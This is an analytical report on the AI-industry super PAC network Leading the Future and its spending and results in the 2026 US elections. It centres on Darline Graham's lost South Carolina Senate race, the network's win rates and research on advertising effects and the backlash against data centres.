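The $4.8 million figure is the most complete. Building the Future, the network's pro-data-centre super PAC, spent $2.51 million of it, all from mid-October onwards. That leaves about $2.29 million for American Mission, almost exactly the total that Citation Needed showed on 21 October. American Mission had therefore probably spent nearly all of that by then, and Building the Future paid for most of the network's activity in the last two weeks. This is uncertain because the October total also includes an unknown amount from Fellowship PAC.

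Rouhandeh's figure of $4.5 million probably leaves out payments from the last few days before the vote. It cannot come from the third-quarter filings the article cites, because the quarter ended on 30 September and Citation Needed had recorded only $1.19 million for Graham a week later.

The lowest figure, nearly $4.1 million, comes from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), published the morning after the election. White also runs the tracker from which Sataua took the $4.8 million figure that same day, so the article probably used an older total. The lower number may instead leave out the runoff, since the gap is about the size of American Mission's likely spending there, but White describes the figure as covering both contests.

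The trackers do not separate the runoff from the general election, so the split can only be estimated. States Newsroom found $5 million supporting Graham in the primary and runoff. Palmetto Action and Security Is Strength spent $3.4 million of that, and Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc., spent nearly $830,000, which leaves about $770,000 for American Mission and anyone else. The $5 million is a minimum, so American Mission could have spent somewhat more, but its total had only just passed $1.1 million by late September. About $4 million of the $4.8 million therefore probably went to the general election. The $4.8 million does not seem to include the money for Lindsey Graham, which would bring the network's spending on the seat to almost $5.2 million.

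This was a large sum for the network but not for the race. Folks cites an analysis by the consulting firm Resonance Media, which found that the two sides spent $12.1 million between 20 and 26 October. The Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for Senate Republicans, spent $3.73 million that week. Graham's side spent $6.27 million in total and Andrews's spent $5.83 million, although Democrats had booked more for the following week.

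### "Data Center Darline"

By late September, Andrews's campaign had built a website around the nickname, *Data Center Darline* (2026). The site quotes Graham as saying "We have to have data centers" and "I just said I'm for data centers". It names Greg Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz as donors to the super PAC supporting Graham, and accuses them of trying to buy the seat. Andrews also used the nickname often in campaign appearances.

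An outside group, Government That Works PAC, made the same attack in an ad. Its narrator said that "now data centers are bankrolling her campaign, so they get no regulations", and that Graham would put their needs ahead of voters'. The claim about bankrolling was exaggerated, because the super PACs' money did not pass through Graham's campaign. By 21 October, Andreessen Horowitz, Microsoft, Palantir and one other company, or their executives, had given only $34,116 directly to support Graham, according to Citation Needed. Still, AI investors and executives were paying for a lot of advertising for Graham, and voters might not care much which committee the money came from.

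The ad's claim about regulation had less evidence to support it. Rouhandeh noted that Graham had been in Congress too briefly to have a real record on AI. The remarks her opponents quoted were about building data centres, not preemption, which was the network's main concern.

One of the website's other charges looks weak. It claims that one of Graham's first acts as a senator was to support a bill giving data centres nearly $70 billion in tax breaks. The articles it links to are about the tax law that Congress passed in July 2025, a year before she became a senator.

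Data centres were already a local issue. In Spartanburg, NorthMark Strategies is converting a former Kohler bathroom and kitchen factory into a $2.8 billion computing centre. State regulators ruled in August that the project was exempt from the rules for public power plants, and residents went to court, arguing that they had not had a meaningful public review. In rural Colleton County, farmers worried about data centres' effects on their land and water, while other residents welcomed the investment. The website used both disputes against Graham, although it gave no evidence that she was involved in either. The disputes made the nickname easier to understand, because voters did not need an opinion on AI to worry about a nearby power plant or a higher electricity bill.

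Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed building data centres in their community. That made Building the Future a risky sponsor for a candidate already under attack over data centres. Leaving AI out of ads, as the network had mostly done elsewhere, would not have helped much in South Carolina, because Andrews was telling voters who had paid for them.

### The polls and the result

A New York Times/Siena poll published on 28 October showed the candidates tied at 48%. Andrews finished about three points above that and Graham about one point below, differences well within the normal error of a single poll. By the time the poll came out, American Mission had probably spent nearly all its money and Building the Future had been advertising for about two weeks. If the ads had raised Graham's support by then, they had at most brought the race to a tie.

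Polls taken before the heaviest advertising are a poor guide to its effect. Democrats were already optimistic about some of these polls in September, but both parties then greatly increased their spending, so we cannot credit any later change in the polls to the network alone. Political Wire's *Senate Democrats’ Super PAC Spends in South Carolina* (2026) cites a Politico report that the Democrats' main Senate super PAC was adding $750,000 for Andrews five days before the vote.

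Darline Graham lost by 4.4 points, about 22 points worse than Trump did in the state in 2024 and 15 points worse than her brother, Lindsey Graham, did in 2020. Trump had won by 17.9 points and Lindsey Graham by 10.3, according to *Annie Andrews Beats Darline Graham, Delivering South Carolina Shock* (Silverman and Frank, 2026). Democrats did well across the country in 2026, but a national swing alone would not usually be enough to win a seat like this one.

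### What decided the race?

A week before the vote, Folks attributed the close contest to Lindsey Graham's death, Trump's decision to back Graham's sister, Andrews's move towards economic issues, and high prices, especially for fuel after the start of the war with Iran. AI was not among the reasons given. Folks strongly opposed both Grahams, so the criticism of Trump's choice is not neutral. But the runoff shows how divided Republicans were. Nearly half of the voters chose Norman after groups supporting Graham had attacked him heavily, and Folks reported that Norman had no interest in helping Graham in November.

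Graham was also an inexperienced candidate. She had presented this as a strength, answering "Guilty as charged" to critics who said she was not a politician. But a week before the runoff, she said in a debate that she was "not that informed on national security", according to Semafor's *Trump tries to pull Darline Graham to victory in South Carolina* (2026). Jaime Harrison, the Democrat who lost to Lindsey Graham in 2020, argued in Semafor's *‘A path to victory’* that she lacked her brother's fundraising network, political operation and relationships across the state. He was only partly right, because States Newsroom found that much of her brother's team and many of his backers had moved to her campaign.

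Andrews gave a wider set of reasons for her support. She told Rouhandeh before the vote that people wanted a senator who would bring down prices, end the war, repair health care and "stand up to data centers and special interests", a list that also covered most of the other Democratic themes of the year. CBS News' *Annie Andrews wins South Carolina 2026 Senate election, flipping seat for Democrats* (2026) summarized her campaign as being about health care, affordability and corruption, without mentioning AI. The Democratic super PAC's late ads were also about rising costs and corruption. Graham's team did not respond when Rouhandeh asked about the AI money.

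AI mattered in the race, but it was more likely a supporting issue than the main reason Graham lost. The attack on data centres gave Andrews a concrete local example of both rising costs, because of electricity bills, and corruption, because of the super PAC's donors. The network's own money helped to supply that example. Even without it, a Democrat facing an untested opponent, a divided Republican Party and high fuel prices already had a good case.

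The runoff may have mattered more. Andrews told Semafor that her campaign's polling had shown Graham would be easier to beat than Norman. A campaign has reasons to say this about its opponent, and American Mission was only a minor spender in the runoff. But if the poll was right, the network helped Republicans choose Graham, the weaker candidate, and then spent about $4 million trying to get her elected.

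## How did its other candidates do in November, and what was its overall record?

The network won about 90% of its November races but lost at least three competitive ones. Besides Darline Graham, Aaron Flint lost in Montana's 1st District and Laurie Buckhout lost in North Carolina's 1st. Most of its other candidates were in safe seats, where a win shows little about the network's influence.

### The close races

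| Candidate | Seat | Late October rating | Network spending | Election it was for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham (R) | South Carolina Senate | Toss-up or lean | $4.80 million | Runoff and general | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Aaron Flint (R) | Montana 1st | Toss-up or lean | $590,000 | Primary | Lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| Laurie Buckhout (R) | North Carolina 1st | Toss-up or lean | $509,000 | Primary | Lost, 46.8% to 50.1% |
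| Jared Moskowitz (D) | Florida 25th | Apparently safer | $260,000 to $310,000 | Primary | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |

White still listed Flint's race as too close to call on the morning after the election. But Flint had already conceded to the Democrat, Sam Forstag, and the election data company Decision Desk HQ had projected Forstag as the winner, Sataua reported. In the spring, Fox News had described the district as reliably Republican.

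Buckhout conceded to the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis, who won by about three points. She had also looked like a safe choice at first. The day after she won her primary in March, Axios called her seat red, and the network's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, predicted that she and two Texas winners would be "champions for innovation in Congress". The network does not appear to have spent anything on her after the primary. In the general election, the Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against her, more than the network had spent helping her in the primary.

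All three losses were in seats that observers had expected Republicans to win when the network first got involved. Those seats became competitive in a very good year for Democrats. The party won at least 257 of the 435 House seats and ended up with 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Primary Democrats' *2026 midterm results*, a page on a site that tracks pro-Israel groups' support for politicians.

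Moskowitz was the network's only winner among the closest races Sataua described. Defending Our Values, the Republican arm of the rival AI network Public First, spent $857,426 supporting his opponent, Scott Singer, about three times what Think Big spent on Moskowitz. Estimates of Think Big's spending range from Sataua's $259,574 to CNBC's $310,000. Public First lost despite spending more, as it had in the Bores race.

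Jay Feely, a Republican, ran for Arizona's 1st District. American Mission made three payments supporting him on 24 June, before the primary, totaling $616,448, according to Tech Influence Watch. On 4 November, White listed the race as too close to call, along with the race in California's 34th, where the network had endorsed the Democratic incumbent, Jimmy Gomez. Seven House races were still uncalled in Primary Democrats' mid-November count.

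### The safe seats

At least 26 other candidates the network had spent money to support were on the November ballot. None was in the 16 races that White classed as competitive. For example, the Cook Political Report rated the Louisiana and Wyoming Senate seats Solid Republican and Ritchie Torres's New York district Solid Democratic, according to Citation Needed. The amounts below are from Sledge's count of primary spending.

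| Candidate | Seat | Primary spending |
|---|---|---|
| Melissa Bean (D) | Illinois 8th | $1.14 million |
| Ben McAdams (D) | Utah 1st | $1.13 million |
| Ritchie Torres (D) | New York 15th | $1.11 million |
| Jim Kingston (R) | Georgia 1st | $960,000 |
| Amanda McKinney (R) | Washington 4th | $779,000 |
| Chris Gober (R) | Texas 10th | $747,000 |
| Dan Koh (D) | Massachusetts 6th | $705,000 |
| Clay Fuller (R) | Georgia 14th | $687,000 |
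| Andy Barr (R) | Kentucky Senate | $676,000 |
| Julia Letlow (R) | Louisiana Senate | $667,000 |
| Rob Menendez (D) | New Jersey 8th | $638,000 |
| Jimmy Panetta (D) | California 19th | $599,000 |
| Tom Sell (R) | Texas 19th | $579,000 |
| Joseph Morelle (D) | New York 25th | $571,000 |
| Jessica Steinmann (R) | Texas 8th | $511,000 |
| Kevin Hern (R) | Oklahoma Senate | $473,000 |
| Harriet Hageman (R) | Wyoming Senate | $333,000 |
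| Barry Moore (R) | Alabama Senate | $330,000 |
| Val Hoyle (D) | Oregon 4th | $292,000 |
| Yvette Clarke (D) | New York 9th | $289,000 |
| Kurt Alme (R) | Montana Senate | $286,000 |
| Houston Gaines (R) | Georgia 10th | $281,000 |
| Greg Stanton (D) | Arizona 4th | $265,000 |
| Jay Obernolte (R) | California 23rd | $259,000 |
| Jace Yarbrough (R) | Texas 32nd | $129,000 |
| Chris McGowan (R) | Iowa 4th | $103,000 |

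On 13 November, White wrote that the two industries' super PACs had not lost any race in which their candidate was certain to win. If that covers everyone in the table, all 26 won. This may slightly overstate the record, because White's breakdown of crypto spending includes four favourites in safe or likely seats who won their primaries with crypto support and then lost in November. One similar loss among the network's candidates would lower its win rate by about three percentage points.

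The network kept spending on some of these candidates after their primaries. Citation Needed gives whole-cycle totals of $1.2 million for Letlow and $985,500 for Morelle. Subtracting primary spending leaves roughly $500,000 and $400,000 for the general election. The same calculation gives about $200,000 for Barr and little or nothing for Bean, McAdams and Torres.

Hern's case shows how uncertain the split between primary and general election spending can be. American Mission's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed on 10 June, shows $220,617 spent supporting him. Tech Influence Watch lists another $252,901 on 2 July for the general election. The total, $473,518, is almost exactly the amount that Sledge counts as primary spending, so more than half of that amount was probably for the general election.

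The network also added candidates after the primaries. Citation Needed counts 50 in all, including Bores. One likely addition is Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat whom the network had endorsed. Gottheimer won a Solid Democratic seat after AI and crypto super PACs together spent $512,385 supporting him, according to White. The network had also endorsed Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, but Citation Needed found no super PAC spending in that race. Liccardo won easily, and counting endorsements like his would improve the network's record without requiring it to spend money.

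Candidates who win safe seats will not necessarily vote for light regulation either. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Hoyle, Menendez and Torres had all said AI needs to be regulated, for reasons that included privacy, jobs and the environment. Their wins did not add three opponents of regulation to Congress, though the network may have hoped to influence how they would regulate AI.

### Alliance for a Better Future's losses

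Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group separate from the network, supported four Republicans in competitive Senate races. All four lost, in some of the best-known defeats for AI money.

| Candidate | State | AI money in support | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mike Rogers | Michigan | Just over $1 million | Abdul El-Sayed |
| Susan Collins | Maine | $810,000 | Troy Jackson |
| Ashley Hinson | Iowa | $171,000 | Josh Turek |
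| Roger Marshall | Kansas | $81,000 | Adam Hamilton |

About $2.1 million in AI money was spent on these four races, less than half of what the network spent on Graham. White's post-election article includes them in a combined tally for the AI and crypto industries, whose side lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. Leading the Future's network lost only one of the nine, in South Carolina. Alliance for a Better Future lost four, although crypto groups had also spent in Michigan and Iowa. Crypto money was also spent on the other four, in Ohio, Texas, Wisconsin and Alabama, and Public First spent in Alabama too.

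The combined dollar figures are even less useful for judging the network. White found that $74.7 million was spent on the losing side of the twelve races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Crypto groups spent most of the losing money on the Ohio Senate race.

### State contests

Leading the Future also spent money on state politics, mostly in Florida, where it pledged $5 million to help Byron Donalds become governor. Axios reported that it moved $3 million to a state committee, American Mission Florida, in the first three months of 2026. In Kansas, it spent $800,000 supporting Ty Masterson, the state Senate president, who won the Republican primary for governor in August, according to Jenkins. If the network paid the Florida pledge in full, the two campaigns would make up almost a third of the roughly $18 million that its federal spending reports don't account for.

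Donalds would be a doubtful win for Leading the Future even if he became governor. Public First also ran ads for him, citing his apparent opposition to federal preemption, which is Leading the Future's main goal. By August he had announced a federal bill to regulate data centres and signalled support for an AI bill of rights proposed by Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis. Both networks may simply have wanted good relations with the Republican frontrunner in a large state.

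The network also endorsed 18 Republican candidates for state legislatures in Arizona, Florida, Georgia, Michigan, Mississippi, Pennsylvania, Texas and Utah. Zac Moffatt, one of its leaders, said in April that states "play a critical role in getting this right". Hunt later told Jenkins that AI policy belonged at the federal level because it was hard to balance protection and innovation state by state. The two statements are compatible if the network wanted allies in the states until Congress acted, but endorsing legislators also gave it a way to influence the state laws it hoped Congress would override.

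White and Sataua cover only federal races, so their tallies of the network's record leave out Donalds, Masterson and the 18 legislative candidates.

### Four ways to calculate the record

The network's success rate depends on which elections are counted. The figures below assume that all 26 candidates in safe seats won. They also include Graham, Flint, Buckhout and Moskowitz, for a total of 30 candidates on the November ballot.

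| What counts | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates on the November ballot | 27 of 30 | 90% |
| The same, plus Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost his primary | 27 of 31 | 87% |
| Every primary and November election separately | 58 of 62 | 94% |
| November races rated toss-up or lean | 0 of 3 | 0% |
| The same, plus Moskowitz | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Money supporting candidates, all elections | About $21 million of $29.4 million | 72% |
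| Money supporting candidates, general election only | $5 million to $6 million of about $10 million | 50% to 60% |

These counts leave out Feely. A win for him would be the network's first in a race that White classed as competitive, while a loss would make its record in those races zero of four. The counts also leave out Marilyn Strickland, Jeremy Moss and Johnny Garrett, who had late primaries. If all three won their safe seats, the first rate would rise only from 90% to 91%.

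Including primaries lowers the win rate to 87% if each candidate counts once, because of Jackson's defeat. The rate rises to 94% if each election counts separately, because Flint and Buckhout each won a primary before losing in November. The 62 elections in that count also include Lindsey Graham's primary win a month before he died.

The record looks worse in dollars because Graham received so much. She and her late brother account for $5.2 million, and Jackson, Flint and Buckhout for another $2.5 million. About 26% of the money supporting candidates therefore went to losing campaigns, and another 2% went to Feely. In the general election alone, the losing share was between 40% and 48%, depending on how much of Graham's money counts toward the runoff.

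Including the $8.2 million spent against Bores raises the share of the network's money that achieved its goal to about 78%. Citation Needed counts a goal as achieved if the candidate a group supported won or the one it opposed lost. This rule ignores the winner's views, so Bores's loss counts as a success even though the winner, Micah Lasher, supports AI safeguards.

### How White and Fortune count

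White uses the Cook Political Report's ratings and treats only toss-up and lean races as competitive. For races rated likely or solid, White's results page lists money that helped the favourite separately from money that helped the underdog, and races with substantial money on both sides are treated as mixed. The page covers crypto and AI groups together, with separate scores for primary and general election money.

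In an article for Fortune, Sataua instead lists candidates in the most competitive races with money from Leading the Future or Public First, giving each candidate's total for the whole cycle next to the November result. The $590,000 would count as a success on White's results page, because the network spent it on a primary that Flint won, but Sataua lists it beside Flint's defeat in November.

Sataua and White also differ on Moskowitz, whose race Sataua includes among the most competitive but White leaves out of his 16. White called Buckhout's race "mixed" because AI groups were on both sides and the Guardrails Alliance had wanted her to lose, but it counts as a loss in Leading the Future's own record.

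White used Cook's ratings from 20 October for the Senate and 23 October for the House. By then South Carolina was competitive, although Cook had rated it Solid Republican earlier in the year. Late ratings are better for judging how close a race was on election day, but earlier ones show more about how competitive the network thought a race was when it spent money there. Using the ratings from when the network first spent might remove all three losses from the competitive group and leave almost no races in it.

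Sledge's analysis for The Intercept used different ratings, from the analytics site FiftyPlusOne. Bot Mutiny reported that, by those ratings, 31% of the network's $7.4 million in general election spending up to 26 October had gone to competitive races. That is about $2.3 million, all of it for Graham. Sledge also found that only 5% of the two AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. This share is much lower because the total includes their primary spending.

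### Why favourites produce a high win rate

Suppose a group endorses ten candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning, and does nothing to help them. It can expect an average of 9.5 wins. If the races are independent, it has about a 60% chance of a perfect record and a 91% chance of at least nine wins, in which case it could truthfully advertise a success rate of 90% or more without having influenced any voters.

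If the group's advertising raised the chance of winning from 95% to 96% for each of ten candidates who were already likely to win, the expected number of wins would rise from 9.5 to 9.6, a difference far too small to see in the results of one election. In ten races with even odds, advertising that raised each candidate's chance by five points would add half a seat on average. An effect would therefore be easier to detect in competitive races, although ten of them would still be too few to prove one.

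The network had 26 candidates in safe seats. If each had a 95% chance of winning without help, about 25 would win on average, so 26 wins would be hardly better than expected. The network's primary spending could still have helped some of these candidates reach November, so the money was not necessarily wasted.

Its three losses in competitive races are not strong evidence of failure either. With even odds in each race, a group would lose all three one time in eight. All three candidates were Republicans in a Democratic year, and their results were probably correlated, so losing all three was more likely than that.

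The crypto industry had already achieved similar win rates. White checked forecasts for 39 candidates endorsed in 2024 by Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to the crypto exchange Coinbase. Forecasters gave 27 of them at least a 90% chance of winning, and 32 were incumbents.

### Fairshake's 86 wins in 93 races

Fairshake advertised a similar win rate after the 2026 elections. Its spokesman told the newsletter Crypto In America that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White divided the races by how competitive they were and found a much weaker record.

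| Fairshake's races | Wins | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Its own total | 86 of 93 | 92% |
| Clear or likely favourites (White) | 74 of 74 | 100% |
| Competitive races (White) | 10 of 18 | 56% |

White's figures add up to 84 wins in 92 races, which differs from Fairshake's count by only two wins and one race. Favourites made up about 80% of the total, so Fairshake could have lost every competitive race and still claimed a success rate of about 80%.

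About half of the $154.5 million that Fairshake spent went to candidates who lost. It did better in competitive primaries than in competitive November races, where it won only one of four. That win was in Nebraska, where it spent $13.5 million against Dan Osborn, the independent who challenged Senator Pete Ricketts.

The fairest comparison with Leading the Future would also include competitive primaries, though these cannot be identified from November ratings. The network's money was most likely to matter in the primaries that Kingston, Gober, Bean, Koh and McAdams won, and Jackson's loss was also in an open contest. Adding those six primaries to the three competitive losses in November gives five wins in nine races, or 56%, the same rate as Fairshake's. The match depends on which primaries count as competitive, but a record a little better than even seems to describe both groups more fairly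 than 0% or 90%.

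## Did its money, or the backlash against it, change any results?

Three Republicans backed by the network lost: Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, and Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina in House races. The three common explanations are that the network's advertisements failed to persuade voters, that AI money made its candidates less popular, and that 2026 was such a good year for Democrats that these Republicans would have lost anyway. All three could be partly true, but the national swing explains the most. Voters clearly disliked data centres, but there is little direct evidence that this made the network's candidates lose. If the network's money changed any result, it probably did so in a primary.

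### How much does advertising persuade?

Most research on general elections finds small effects. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments, 40 earlier ones and nine new ones. In a typical experiment, researchers randomly choose which voters get a visit, a phone call or a leaflet, and later compare their choice of candidate with everyone else's. The average effect was zero in both the earlier and the new experiments. Contact long before an election sometimes changed minds, but the effect faded before people voted. Few of the experiments tested television ads, so they are better evidence about canvassing and mail than about television.

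*The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) found that television ads win votes. It covered elections from 2000 to 2018 for offices from president down to state treasurer. Campaigns don't place their ads at random, so the researchers used two methods to isolate the effect. They compared changes in a county's vote between elections with changes in the balance of advertising there. They also compared neighbouring counties on either side of a border between television markets, where similar people see different amounts of advertising. The ads worked mainly by changing minds rather than by getting supporters to vote, and they had much larger effects in less prominent races than in presidential ones.

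Even so, the effects are modest. *Political Advertising and Election Results* (Spenkuch and Toniatti, 2018) used television-market borders to study presidential elections. It found that when a party's advertising advantage grew by one standard deviation (a measure of how much that advantage typically varies between places), its margin grew by about half a percentage point. Graham lost by 4.4 points. Ads probably matter more in a Senate race, but she would still have needed a very large advertising advantage to win. The network never gave her one, since each side was spending about $6 million a week by late October. Her defeat is therefore weak evidence that the network's ads were worse than anyone else's.

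Failed advertising is an even weaker explanation for Flint's and Buckhout's losses, because the network apparently spent nothing on either after the primaries. The effects of spring ads would have worn off by November. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment with about $2 million of ads for a governor seeking re-election. The campaign let the researchers randomize when the ads began in each television market and how many ran. The ads strongly affected voters' preferences, but only briefly.

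Newer studies also find small effects. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election* (Allcott and colleagues, 2025) studied about 63,000 users and found that removing political ads from some users' feeds for six weeks had no detectable effect on turnout or opinions of the candidates. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 tests that campaigns had run on their own ads. Some ads persuaded noticeably better than others, but it was hard to predict which ones. This favours groups with enough money to test many ads and run the best ones widely.

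### Why primaries are different

Kalla and Broockman's average effect of zero applies only to general elections. They found signs that campaigns can persuade voters in primaries and ballot measures, where people can't rely on party labels. Persuasion also depends on how much voters already know about a candidate. In *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?* (2022), the same researchers tested messages during the 2020 presidential race and found that information about Joe Biden changed more minds than information about Donald Trump, whom voters knew better.

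Ads should therefore work best for a little-known candidate in a primary, especially if opponents can't match them. Chris Gober's race in Texas fits this description, since American Mission paid for nearly half of his advertising. But there are far fewer experiments on primaries, and none shows how many votes a campaign like his would win. A small effect could have changed the result only in a close race. Alex Bores's four-point loss in Manhattan was close enough, but the attacks on him also brought him money and attention.

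### A swing of nearly 15 points

Democrats won the national House vote by about 14 points, two years after Kamala Harris lost the popular vote by 1.5. The average shift towards Democrats was 14.8 points across the 411 House races in which both parties had a candidate, according to an analysis by the newsletter Inside Elections quoted in Political Wire's *The 30 House Districts That Shifted the Most in 2026* (2026).

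The Democratic victory was expected. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) reported that, before the vote, forecasters and betting markets put the chance of a Democratic House at between 84% and 98%. *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* (Garofalo, 2026) listed several causes unrelated to AI: high prices, the war in Iran and its effect on fuel costs, and the usual midterm losses for the president's party.

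An average shift would turn a seat that Trump won by 11 points into a Democratic win by about four. The day after the election, Republicans had not yet won any House seat that Trump had carried by less than 11 points, according to a Reuters report quoted in Political Wire's *Few Republican Seats Were Safe* (2026). Flint and Buckhout both ran in districts that Trump had carried by close to 11 points.

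| Candidate | Trump's 2024 margin | Candidate's 2026 margin | Shift to Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham, South Carolina | 17.9 points | Lost by 4.4 | 22.3 points |
| Aaron Flint, Montana 1st | About 11 points | Lost by 5.8 | About 17 points |
| Laurie Buckhout, North Carolina 1st | About 11 to 12 points, on the new map | Lost by 3.3 | About 15 points |
| Average of 411 House races | | | 14.8 points |

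Buckhout's result was almost exactly average. Flint did about two points worse than average, which local conditions could easily explain. AI money isn't needed to explain either result. State politics mattered too. Rakich (2026) found that redrawn maps helped Republicans in Texas and Florida but may have backfired in North Carolina (*Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*).

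Jay Feely, the network's candidate in Arizona's 1st District, also lost, according to Gage, so none of its four Republicans in competitive races won. Trump had carried the district by only about three points, and with an average shift Feely would have lost by about 12. The race was still too close to call the next morning, so he probably did better than that, although Arizona counts its votes slowly. It is hard to see why he would have beaten the average if AI money was badly hurting Republicans.

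The swing against Graham was more than seven points larger than average, so AI could have played a bigger part in her race. But other Republicans also lost Senate races in Texas, which Trump had carried by about 14 points, and in Kansas, which he had carried by about 16. The swings in those states were therefore at least that large, and the network had no candidate in either race.

Graham's inexperience and the split in her party could account for some of the rest, though individual candidates seem to have mattered little in 2026. Bonica (2026), in *Parties Are Electable, Not Candidates*, compared statewide candidates' results in ten key states with each state's combined House vote and found an average gap of 1.3 points. Even in Texas, where Bonica considered the Democrat unusually strong and the Republican unusually weak, the difference was about 3% of voters. This suggests that much of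 the extra swing against Graham may have been against South Carolina Republicans in general. Comparing her with the party's House candidates in the state would be a fairer test than comparing her with Trump.

### How much did voters care about data centres?

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credited opposition to data centres with helping to shape key races. The most quoted evidence is NBC's exit poll, in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial" or "major" factor in their vote. Voters appear to have rated each issue separately, so the same person could call prices, corruption and data centres all crucial. Rating an issue as important also doesn't show that it changed someone's vote.

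But in NBC's October poll, only 3% named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country, according to *It was a data center election after all* (2026) in the libertarian magazine Reason. This doesn't contradict the exit poll, because voters can care about many issues but name only one as the most important. Reason also noted that voters' main worry about data centres is their electricity bills, so polls may count some of this concern as concern about the cost of living. Bonica found that more voters called corruption crucial than any other issue.

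CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that big majorities of voters opposed a data centre in their own community. Most of these opponents voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed local data centres, but they still mostly voted for Republican candidates, so for them, at least, the issue did not outweigh party. The CBS and NBC figures may not be independent, because the television networks usually share an exit poll.

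Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters in a separate exit poll that Hart Research conducted for Climate Power, an advocacy group, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Some of that advantage would come from voters who already preferred Democrats and trusted them on most issues.

### The local ballot measures

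*Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local measures on data centres. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to a Mother Jones article quoted in *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026). Most of the measures proposed bans, pauses or stricter zoning. Some were only advisory, including one in Joliet, Illinois, where nearly 80% of voters said the city council should not approve AI data centres.

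Other counts differ slightly. Reason gives two exceptions among the 41 measures. *The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026) counts 47 measures, some still undecided a week later, and found that 77% of the 265,967 votes cast were for restrictions. It was written for More Perfect Union, an outlet that campaigns on the issue.

These results are very one-sided, but they come from well under 1% of midterm voters. Towns that hold such a vote often already have a dispute over a data centre, so their residents may be more hostile to data centres than other Americans are. The measures were also about nearby construction, so a voter could support a local ban without having a view on whether Congress should override state AI laws, the network's main concern.

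Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026) reported an analysis by a group called Humans First, which found that Republican counties with data centre projects had moved away from the party. Almost everywhere moved away from Republicans in 2026, so the finding would be evidence that data centres affected votes only if these counties moved further than similar ones without projects.

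### Did attacking data centres win votes?

Campaigns acted as if the issue would help them. Tech Oversight found ads about holding technology companies to account in 136 races: 100 for the House, 17 for the Senate and 19 for governor. Its search covered 1 July to 30 October and used terms such as "surveillance" and "kids online" as well as "data center" and "big tech", so the total covers much more than AI. A race needed only one such ad to count. Tech Oversight had no access to the main commercial ad trackers and could not search streaming television, so it probably missed some ads.

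In these races, 125 Democratic campaigns used the theme, compared with 28 Republican ones. Tech Oversight argues that the number is significant because campaigns test their messages before paying to broadcast them. That is reasonable, but the number shows only what campaign staff expected to work. The group also wants Democrats to keep campaigning on the issue.

AdImpact estimated that $173 million was spent on general election ads about data centres, $140 million of it by Democrats and $28 million by Republicans (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026, *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war*). When Axios asked AdImpact for an ad that made an openly positive case for data centres, the firm could not find one.

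The parties had differed less earlier in the year. NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) found that between January and August both parties spent almost the same amount on ads mentioning data centres, and mostly made the same argument about tax breaks and electricity bills. Many candidates in both parties opposed data centres, so voters may have found it hard to punish one party over the issue.

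Reason cited a post on X showing that Democrats who featured data centres in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who did not, which suggests the ads did not help. Reason's explanation is that Republicans had also turned against data centres, leaving Democrats with less of an advantage. The difference could also reflect where the ads ran, because campaigns buy the most ads in close contests, while a Democrat in a safe seat may win easily without mentioning data centres.

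### Did AI money itself cost candidates votes?

Voters who dislike data centres could hold an AI super PAC's support against a candidate only if they knew about it, and the network's ads rarely mentioned AI. Opponents told voters about the support in at least two of the network's competitive races, using the phrase "Data Center Darline" in South Carolina and running an ad about Buckhout's AI super PAC support in North Carolina.

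Research suggests that telling voters about an ad's donors can make the ad less effective. In *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015) showed people attack ads attributed to different sponsors. The ads worked better when attributed to an unknown group than to a candidate, but telling viewers about the group's donors removed that advantage. But a less effective ad does not necessarily drive voters away from the candidate it supports.

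Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) tried to test the idea using members' records on AI, and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost scored as AI "boosters" on its scale. But Republicans in Congress generally favoured data centres, so the finding means little unless we know how many winning Republicans were boosters too.

Public First's results are a better test. It wants stronger AI safeguards, so if voters were rejecting the industry's position, the Republicans it backed should have done better than those Leading the Future backed. The table uses the races Gage lists in each network's record and adds Feely's loss to Leading the Future's.

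| Network | Its Republicans | Its Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 0 of 4 won | 1 of 1 won |
| Public First | 1 of 5 won | 4 of 4 won |

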